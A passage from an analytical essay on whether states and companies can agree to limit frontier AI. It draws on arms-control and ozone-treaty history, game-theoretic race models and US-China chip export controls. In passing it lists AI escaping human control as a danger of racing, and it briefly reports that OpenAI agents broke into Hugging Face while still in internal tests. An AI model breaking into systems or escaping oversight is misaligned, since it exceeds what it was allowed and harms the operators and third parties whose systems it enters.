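Sceptics think the United States lost by these agreements. Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) argues this about a century of American practice and blames an idealistic belief that the other parties will keep their word. Russian violations and the long American dispute with Moscow over the INF Treaty support the argument, but the terms of the agreements support it less well. SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to give up about 270 missiles and bombers, while American forces were already under the limit.

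Several of the treaties ended at least partly because of threats from outside the two parties. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences against terrorists and smaller states. It left the INF Treaty because Russia had developed a banned missile and because China, which was not a party, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

New START broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, objecting to American inspectors at its nuclear sites while the United States was supporting Ukraine. It promised to respect the treaty's caps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In 2025 President Putin offered to observe the caps for another year after the treaty expired, but the United States did not accept. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*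 quotes the official American reason, that a treaty with only one other nuclear power is "simply inappropriate in 2026".

Russia and the United States agreed in February that they needed talks soon. Six months later they were not holding any, according to Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), though Russia said it was keeping to the old limits and the head of the Arms Control Association knew of no American breach. Outsiders can now only estimate how many warheads each side has deployed. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, put the totals in January 2026 at 1,796 for Russia and about 1,770 for the United States, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*. These totals do not prove a violation, because the treaty counted a bomber as one warhead even if it could carry sixteen or more.

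On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the statement set no timetable. China has little reason to accept a cap. It has just over 600 warheads, while the other two are believed to have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). But Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks, so such talks may now be slightly more likely.

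### Ozone, 1987

The Montreal Protocol covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the twentieth century. As substitutes improved, members agreed to phase them out completely.

Members report their own production and trade, but scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018, researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Detection took years, which was fast enough because the gas does its damage over decades, but an agreement on weapons would need to detect violations much sooner.

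Finke counts 197 ratifications of the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals, and no withdrawals. Everyone gained from a thicker ozone layer, and American officials calculated that cuts would benefit the United States more than they cost it, even if it acted alone. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. Members also had to stop trading the chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to cover their costs.

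### The cases against the conditions

The table compares the five cases with the conditions for stable cooperation in the theory of self-enforcing agreements. The entries are judgements made with hindsight, and some are debatable.

| Condition | Baruch Plan | Naval limits | Non-Proliferation Treaty | US-Russian limits | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders prefer mutual restraint | Not in Moscow | Until Japan changed course | Mostly | For most of the period | Yes |
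| They expect a long future together | Doubtful | Until about 1934 | Yes | Until about 2022 | Yes |
| Cheating brings a limited advantage | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Others detect it and react in time | Uncertain | Yes | At declared sites | Yes, until inspections stopped | Mostly |
| Others are willing to punish it | Uncertain | Partly | Often not | Yes, by building more | Yes |
| A small group is enough and includes the essential states | No | Yes | Partly | Until China's build-up | Yes |
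| Relative gains are tolerable | No | For a time | With compensation | While the two were equal | Yes |
| Delay is costly | Not for Moscow | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Members change their behaviour | Never tested | Yes | Probably | Little at first, then a lot | Yes |

The ability to detect violations was evidently not enough to make limits last. When Japan left the naval treaties, its rivals could still count its battleships, and when New START expired, American satellites could still count Russian silos. The rows on relative gains and membership better fit how these treaties ended.

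### How AI compares

Limiting battleships and missiles saved money because they earned none, but an agreement to limit frontier AI would cost its members income. Nuclear energy also had commercial value, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed reactors under inspection. That was possible because a bomb needs material of a kind and purity that inspectors can measure. Nobody has yet found an equally clear line between safe and dangerous training runs. CFCs were profitable too, but they had substitutes, and frontier AI has none. Finke sees AI as a combination of the two problems, because its danger resembles that of nuclear weapons and limiting it would mean forgoing profits, as environmental rules do.

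AI also changes faster than any of the technologies in these cases. A battleship took years to build, while the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to an Epoch AI figure that Finke cites. In Coe and Vaynman's model, faster progress makes a secret effort more likely to succeed before anyone notices, so an agreement needs more intrusive inspections. Limits would also go out of date sooner, because better algorithms would get more out of the same compute.

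Private companies own most of the compute, as they owned the CFC plants, whereas governments owned the warships and missiles. This could make inspections less risky, as Coe and Vaynman expect them to be at civilian sites that play no part in security. But AI data centres hold valuable trade secrets and model weights, and some serve armed forces, so an inspector could still learn much that a government wants to hide.

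AI's mix of civilian and military uses most resembles that of aircraft in the 1920s, which the great powers failed to limit. The same chips can recommend videos or train a model that attacks computer networks. Large data centres are at least as visible as missile silos, but satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing, just as they could not show how many warheads a missile carried in 1972. A finished model is even harder to control because, unlike plutonium or a battleship, it can be copied. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the smaller models with published weights run on ordinary consumer hardware.

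Compute looks unevenly distributed, more like nuclear weapons in 1946, or between China and the two larger nuclear powers today, than like the near equality behind SALT and START. States that were behind and expected to catch up have usually refused to freeze the gap, or have accepted a freeze and later rejected it, as Japan did in 1934. Weaker or poorer states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol in return for technology, protection, money or extra time to comply. China would probably demand much more in return for a cap on compute, since it is a great power that expects to close the gap by itself.

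## Do the incentives of an AI race allow an agreement?

Several researchers have built formal models of whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In most of these models, states can reach an agreement if they see enough danger in racing and not too much to gain from winning. The models can't show how great the danger is, and most of the numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

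### Speed against safety

Much of this work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models a race between several teams, which could be companies or countries, to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams, so at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

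Suppose e is 1, each team knows the other's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader took full precautions, its rival could cut its own safety to just under 0.7 and win. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3. Its rival could then overtake it only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain, so the leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

The table applies the paper's formulas to capabilities between 0 and 2.

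| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity or the number of teams generally lowers the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging projects. Surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know where they stand, because a team that sees a close rival knows it must cut precautions to win. Without that information, a team gains little on average by cutting a few precautions.

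This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to a race between two states. A lead of 0.3 might give a 65% chance of winning if luck matters a lot, and more than 99% if it hardly matters. They call a race decisive when small leads settle the outcome, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut corners if they are close. The second effect is stronger only in very decisive races, so in other races it is safer for both capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own.

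Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy made that race worse, but the launch of Sputnik gave public proof of a close rival, and this made Washington speed up its own satellite programme. Secrecy and openness can therefore each plausibly intensify a race, but these cases don't show which effect is stronger for AI. If more compute reliably produces better models, the AI race may be fairly decisive, which is the more worrying case.

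### Racing or holding back

In other models, states choose whether to race at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries trying to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country follows either a baseline programme or a faster one that pays less attention to risk, and exactly one of them succeeds. If the benefit of being first outweighs the perceived harm of haste, both are likely to accelerate. If the perceived harm is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Despite its title, the report doesn't find that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma.

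*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the prisoner's dilemma and argues for changing two of its payoffs. The table shows one state's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

A mutual race is worth less to each side because it adds several dangers. An AI system might escape human control, its owner might misuse it, or a rival might start a war to stop it. Solving the technical problem of control would remove only the first danger. A race would also leave less time for safety research, and much of that research is useful only if developers can stop when it reveals a danger.

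A lead in AI may not bring dominance, which lowers the value of racing alone. The leader might need to be many steps ahead to dominate, and rivals can copy its models, steal their weights or sabotage its data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that is better whatever the rival does. This is correct but a weak result. In the revised table, racing is just as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A state with the slightest doubt about its rival would therefore race. The argument needs their further claims that cooperation brings extra benefits and that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. If those benefits raised mutual restraint from 3 to 4, for instance, a state would hold back whenever it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. (They intend the numbers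 only as rankings, so the exact odds mean little.)

### How bad must a catastrophe be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much a state must fear losing control of superintelligence before a pause is in its own interest. Two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and wins has none, but is less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C. A state will pause if its rival does when

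C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

and will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ sW(exp(B) − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

where

- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser gains as much as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes all)
- P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice
- s is the safety of a racing state, here 0.85
- B is (1 − s)/σ, the boost from racing, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence

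The table shows the smallest C that makes a pause worthwhile.

| Case | If the rival pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Same as the first case, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with P = 73%, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Its rival, with P = 27% | 2.8 | 13.4 |

In the first case, two equal states race if they consider a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If they consider it more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause without an agreement. Between those values, they face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so an agreement could help. Any government that takes human extinction seriously would presumably put this ratio well above 1.6.

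The leader has less reason to race than the laggard, since it will probably win anyway. If its lead is large, the leader may pause while the laggard races, as happens when P is 90% and C is between about 1 and 3.7. This may be a problem for an agreement between the United States and China, because the state with less compute would need a stronger fear of catastrophe, or compensation, to stop. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model of when states deploy risky technologies, gives more reason for hope, because it finds that weak laggards don't use such a technology until they catch up with the leader.

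In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that chooses the cautious option, which they call a moratorium, can still build superintelligence and win. The option is therefore closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. If a pause left some of the risk in place, or gave up the benefits of superintelligence altogether, states would accept it only at a higher C.

### A worked example

After two states sign an agreement, one may still consider cheating. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) analyse this choice for agreements that rely on special chips, which could produce proof of what they have computed or block forbidden work. The condition they give for this choice applies equally to other ways of checking compliance.

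Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. If one of them cheats, the other eventually finds out and the two race. The condition uses three quantities:

- V is the value of winning the race, compared with keeping the agreement
- p is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both
- w is the chance that the cheat wins if there is no catastrophe

Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. The cheat gets V only if there is no catastrophe and it then wins, so cheating is worth (1 − p) × w × V. The agreement is stable if this is less than 1, or

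w < 1/(V(1 − p))

With V = 1.5 and p = 10%, the right-hand side is 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74, so a state would cheat only if it had about a 74% chance of winning or better. That chance depends largely on how soon the other side notices. It is close to even if the other side notices at once, and much higher if the state can build a lead in secret.

The table gives the chance of winning below which neither state cheats.

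| Value of winning (V) | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = one third | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | any | any |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.75 | any |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Where the figure is below 0.5, a state would rather race on equal terms than keep the agreement, so even instant detection would not save it. Where it is "any", the danger is so great that cheating never pays. This happens when p is at least 1 − 1/V. (Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1/V, which doesn't follow from their own condition.)

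The result depends heavily on V. V is near 1 for a state that mostly wants to keep what it has, and might be from 2 to 10 for one that values every extra bit of territory and resources equally. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. With p at 10%, a state with even odds of winning the race would prefer the agreement only if V is below about 2.2.

The threshold also depends on the assumption that defeat is no better than catastrophe. If losing to the rival were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 0.74 to 0.68, because cheating and then losing would be less bad. But a catastrophe might be far worse than defeat. If it were worth −3.5, no chance of winning, however high, would justify cheating, even with p at only 10%.

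The same condition determines whether a state that is already ahead would join. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning. With V = 1.5 and p = 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than an equal agreement. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 17%, or if the laggard's concessions made the agreement worth more than 1.08. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a deal in which the leader compensates the laggard instead, sharing some technologies in return for the laggard giving up another. They find that when the prize for being first is large, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

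### Companies that pace each other

Companies might restrain themselves without a treaty. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the firms can go. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety research.

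Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 30%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both race, their profits grow by 20% a year, and if both pace, by 10%. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant once firms are ahead of safety research, there are two thresholds:

- Below a disaster risk of 10% a year, the extra growth is worth the danger to both, and pacing can't last.
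- Above 25% a year, a firm at the front gains by slowing down even if its rival races, because slowing costs it half of its own 50% growth.

Between the two thresholds, either racing or pacing can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed, the thresholds would fall to 4% and 10%, because firms would give up less by pacing. Safety research can therefore make AI safer and also make restraint easier.

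Pacing is harder when firms can't see each other's progress. Suppose each firm sees its rival's new models only when they are released, and discounts future profits by 30% a year. With the original numbers, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than the delay in the table.

| Disaster risk per year | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 1.8 years |
| 20% | 4.6 years |

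Restraint can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. But the calculation assumes that a model poses no risk until its developer releases it, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal tests. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which assumes that a firm that stops can't start again, also finds that poor monitoring is harmful. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does, and without good information each waits for the other to stop first.

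Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps firms avoid one. The results differ because teams in the first model choose once and can't respond to each other, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they must take to win. In the second model, information allows each firm to restrain itself on condition that the other does. Publishing capabilities may therefore be unwise before an agreement exists and necessary afterwards.

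### Trust or dominance?

Katzke and Futerman see the race as a stag hunt and think the obstacle to an agreement is trust. By contrast, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a passage in which he called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful".

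Whether Aarne and Petrie's condition favors an agreement depends on the values put into it. If V is 1.5 and p is a third, a state never gains by cheating, but if V is 4 and p is 10%, it would race even with only a 30% chance of winning. Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, how much winning is worth, and how likely one's own side is to win.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a system that could bring dominance is also dangerous to build. If they are right, anyone who raises their estimate of V should also raise their estimate of p, which helps the case for trust. But p may have to rise a lot to keep the agreement as stable as before. If V goes from 1.5 to 4, for example, p must go from 10% to 66%.

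Supporters of racing can reply that safety research could reduce the danger, and that slowing AI could also slow this research, since researchers may need the most advanced models both to study and to help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a race leaves less time for safety work at each level of capability, and that better technical control of AI would not prevent a war or deliberate misuse. They seem right about war and misuse, but it is harder to say how much a slower pace would help technical safety, because nobody knows how difficult the problem is.

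The two great powers are most likely to disagree about their chances of winning. An American official who looks at the gap in compute might put the American chance at 80% or more, while one who looks at how quickly Chinese developers copy American models might put it much lower. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt that leads last, both the chance of dominance and the reward for being slightly ahead are smaller.

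### What do the leaders believe?

The evidence is thin and consists mostly of public statements, which leaders also use to bargain and to please voters. Official American statements have favoured racing. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Neither document shows how likely officials think a catastrophe is, and "winning" could mean selling the most chips and software rather than gaining military dominance.

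The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' autumn meeting. This suggests that both governments thought the danger was worth discussing, but not that either would give up a lead because of it.

The evidence suggests that China was not in an all-out race, at least until 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in public rhetoric or investment for the view that China was racing to AGI. Later that year, however, the head of Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is evidence of one company's ambition, and perhaps of the government's tolerance of it, but not of a state policy.

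The two governments' decisions on chips may be more informative. Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again, and Beijing has restricted them. Neither decision fits a government that expects a decisive lead within a few years and would do anything to get it. But both decisions have other explanations, such as protecting Nvidia's revenue and supporting China's own chipmakers.

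Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing AI so that safety research could catch up, and that fellow AI company heads Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Amodei and Altman had earlier argued that democracies must build AGI before authoritarian states do. The two positions are compatible if a company wants to slow down only when its rivals do too, as in a stag hunt. Critics suspect a commercial motive, since government limits could protect the leading companies.

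Roussel and colleagues argue that growing fear of losing control of AI is making a moratorium more feasible. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, polls, and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence of concern among experts and the public, but weaker evidence of concern among governments. One of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, was revoked after the change of administration.

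### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as a single player, although its leaders also compete at home. A president who faces an election within four years may get the credit for a lead in AI and leave most of the danger to a successor. But public opinion could discourage racing. In a February 2026 Pew poll cited in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

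Companies are missing from most of the models too. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the choice between speed and caution, but American developers compete with each other as well as with China. Companies also influence what officials believe about the race. OpenAI, for example, has argued that strict copyright rules would damage America's chances against China.

Adding more states would probably make restraint harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 67% when everyone's capability is public. Roussel and colleagues also expect extra players to shrink the range in which a pause is rational. This may matter less for now, since few states besides the United States and China have the compute to compete at the frontier.

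The models' most serious omission may be disagreement about risk. Most of them give both sides the same estimate of the danger, or treat it as a known fact. Suppose China puts the chance of catastrophe at one third and values winning at 1.5, while the United States puts the chance at 5% and values winning at 2. By Aarne and Petrie's condition, China would never cheat, but the United States would if its chance of winning were above 53%. China, knowing this, would have little reason to sign. The agreement's stability therefore depends on the less worried side, and evidence of danger helps only if it convinces that side.

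## Does concentrated computing power help or hinder cooperation?

A few states and companies control the supply of advanced chips, so very few parties would have to agree to a limit on frontier AI. But concentration also gives one great power a lead that it may refuse to give up and its rival may refuse to accept. So far, concentration has made it easier to impose rules on countries that need foreign chips, but has done much less to help the United States and China cooperate.

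### The case on each side

Few states hold frontier compute, and small groups can reach and police agreements more easily than large ones. Large training runs also need large data centres, and there are few of these to monitor. The states that perform the hardest steps in chipmaking could strengthen an agreement by supplying chips only to its members.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 illustrates how such a scheme might work. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it let 18 allies buy advanced chips without a licence and blocked sales to China, Russia and other states under US arms embargoes. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced national caps. A company from one of these countries could qualify for more than six times its country's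 cap if it passed a US certification and reconsidered its business with embargoed states, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether the capped countries would have complied or looked elsewhere for chips.

The United States, as the leader in computing power, has the least to gain from equal rules. It can already slow China by refusing export licences, without accepting any limit itself. A treaty would have to offer it something more, such as access to Chinese data centres or a lower risk of catastrophe. China would probably see a cap at today's ratio of computing power as permanent second place. Japan accepted that position for its navy in 1922 and rejected it in 1934.

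States without compute have a different complaint, which is that they would have to live under rules that others wrote. *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) describes a hierarchy in which a few states and firms control the AI frontier and everyone else has less sovereignty. States without compute can't stop a deal between the United States and China, but they could undermine one by hosting data centres for companies that want to escape it, though only if they can get the chips.

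### How a trade network becomes a weapon

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state can turn trade and financial ties into power over others. They called this weaponised interdependence, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Companies build networks for ordinary business reasons. Newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, so most traffic comes to pass through a few hubs.
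2. The hubs end up in a few countries, mainly the United States and its allies.
3. A government with legal power over a hub can make it reveal who is dealing with whom. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a design for a prison in which one guard can watch every cell.
4. The government can also order the hub to cut somebody off, which they call the chokepoint effect.
5. States that fear this look for other routes, and if enough of them succeed, the hub loses its power.

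One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries the messages banks use to move money between countries. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

The chip industry has similar hubs. According to figures Weymouth cites, Nvidia has 92% of the market for data-centre graphics chips and TSMC has 65% of contract chipmaking. US law also applies abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, many sales of chips made in Taiwan with US technology require US permission, even after a foreign company builds the chips into servers.

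China has chokepoints too. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of natural graphite and 36% of mined antimony, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Each great power can therefore hurt the other, which is a better starting point for a bargain than one-sided dependence.

### Chip controls and counter-controls

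In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts. A year later it extended the restrictions to less powerful chips and more kinds of equipment, apparently in part to match new Japanese and Dutch limits. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that the revision also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, because buyers were routing chips through third countries.

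According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China has controlled exports of some critical minerals since 2023. It added a ban aimed at the United States in December 2024. The table follows the sequence in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and adds some American rules.

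| When | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Widens its controls on chip technology and equipment | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April 2025 | Announces worldwide tariffs | Controls exports of seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extends restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Imposes sweeping controls on rare earths |
| November 2025 | Suspends the rule on subsidiaries for a year | Suspends the rare-earth controls of October and the minerals ban |
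| January 2026 | Considers licences for some chips case by case | – |
| November 2026 | Restricts data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Threatens countermeasures but keeps the minerals ban on hold |

The latest American rule, which came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later, closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips that others had bought. Specialists had discussed this gap since at least January 2025, when speakers in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* described Chinese companies renting chips from American cloud firms and in Malaysia. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that companies with Chinese parents need a licence to buy advanced chips, wherever those companies are located (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), but Chinese companies could still rent them.

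Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre outside the United States will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so operators can't avoid the rule by splitting a job between sites. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence.

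The rule has both of Farrell and Newman's effects. The licence is the chokepoint, and the panopticon is the duty of chip suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and who owns them. Stan (2026) points out in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that Chinese companies may still rent computing power inside the United States. The rule may therefore move some Chinese AI work to places where American officials can more easily see it and stop it.

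### Do the controls give Washington leverage?

Controls give Washington leverage over AI rules only if China would rather accept the rules than go without American chips. Suppose that full access to the chips is worth a to China and that accepting the rules costs it c. China can replace a share s of that value with its own, smuggled or rented chips. It puts the chance that Washington would really lift the controls in return at r. Accepting is then worthwhile if

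r(1 − s)a > c

Let a be 10 and c be 3. If China is certain of relief, it accepts as long as it can replace less than 70% of the chips' value. If it puts the chance of relief at 50%, that limit falls to 40%. If it puts the chance at 30% or lower, it never accepts, however badly it needs the chips. Leverage therefore falls if China can find substitutes or believes the controls will stay whatever it does.

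American policy has given Beijing little reason to expect relief from export controls in return for accepting AI rules. The January 2026 policy change allowed case-by-case licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions covered sufficient American supply, testing in the United States and checks on customers, but not how China develops AI. By September the licensed chips were still not reaching China, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), though Beijing's own import restrictions may be partly responsible. In November Trump suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

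In 2025, China suspended its new rare-earth controls worldwide and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries in exchange, according to Squire Patton Boggs. This shows that governments can bargain with such controls. But each side mostly regained what the other had just taken away, and neither accepted a limit on AI.

### Do they speed up substitution?

Trump has made the usual argument that export controls push China to make its own chips. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Controls on chips do reduce the competition Chinese chipmakers face at home, but controls on equipment and memory make it harder for those chipmakers to expand.

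The second effect seems stronger so far. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a June study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts China's production of AI chips at 1% to 4% of the American level in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026. China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, so its drive for self-sufficiency began long before the 2022 controls. But nobody knows how much it would have spent without them, and its output relative to America's could be much higher in the 2030s. This is why the equipment controls matter most to Beijing. An analyst quoted by CNA expects that a bill in Congress to tighten them further would be "a pretty big red line".

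### Do they spoil talks?

The November 2026 rule is a useful test because it came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting its minerals. The rule strained that bargain. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

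The meeting went ahead anyway. Trump announced afterwards that the two would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but didn't say what they would be. On 24 November China extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027, although letting it lapse would have restored the ban. Two months earlier the leaders had agreed on an AI safety channel while the older chip controls were in force, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

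Controls have therefore not stopped talks about the least demanding forms of cooperation. These events are weak evidence about more demanding cooperation, and China may only be waiting for the truce to end on 10 January. Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA, thinks talks on AI safety have become less likely, but she blames a scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China, and infighting in Washington that leaves Beijing unsure whom to talk to. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes another economist who thinks the infighting gives Beijing a reason to stay close to the president.

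From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their export controls through COCOM, an informal committee in Paris. Its members kept lists of goods to withhold from the communist countries, and any member could veto an exception. Some restricted goods still got through. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied equipment that helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. Because several members made the same goods, each had to trust the others not to sell what it withheld. The United States has more control over AI chips because nobody outside its reach makes equally good ones in quantity.

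The superpowers signed SALT I and the INF Treaty while COCOM's export controls were in force, so the controls did not prevent arms control. But COCOM restricted machine tools and computers, while the treaties limited missiles. In AI, the United States is withholding the same chips that a limit would cover, so China could reasonably suspect that a cap on compute was another form of export control.

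### A club around the supply chain

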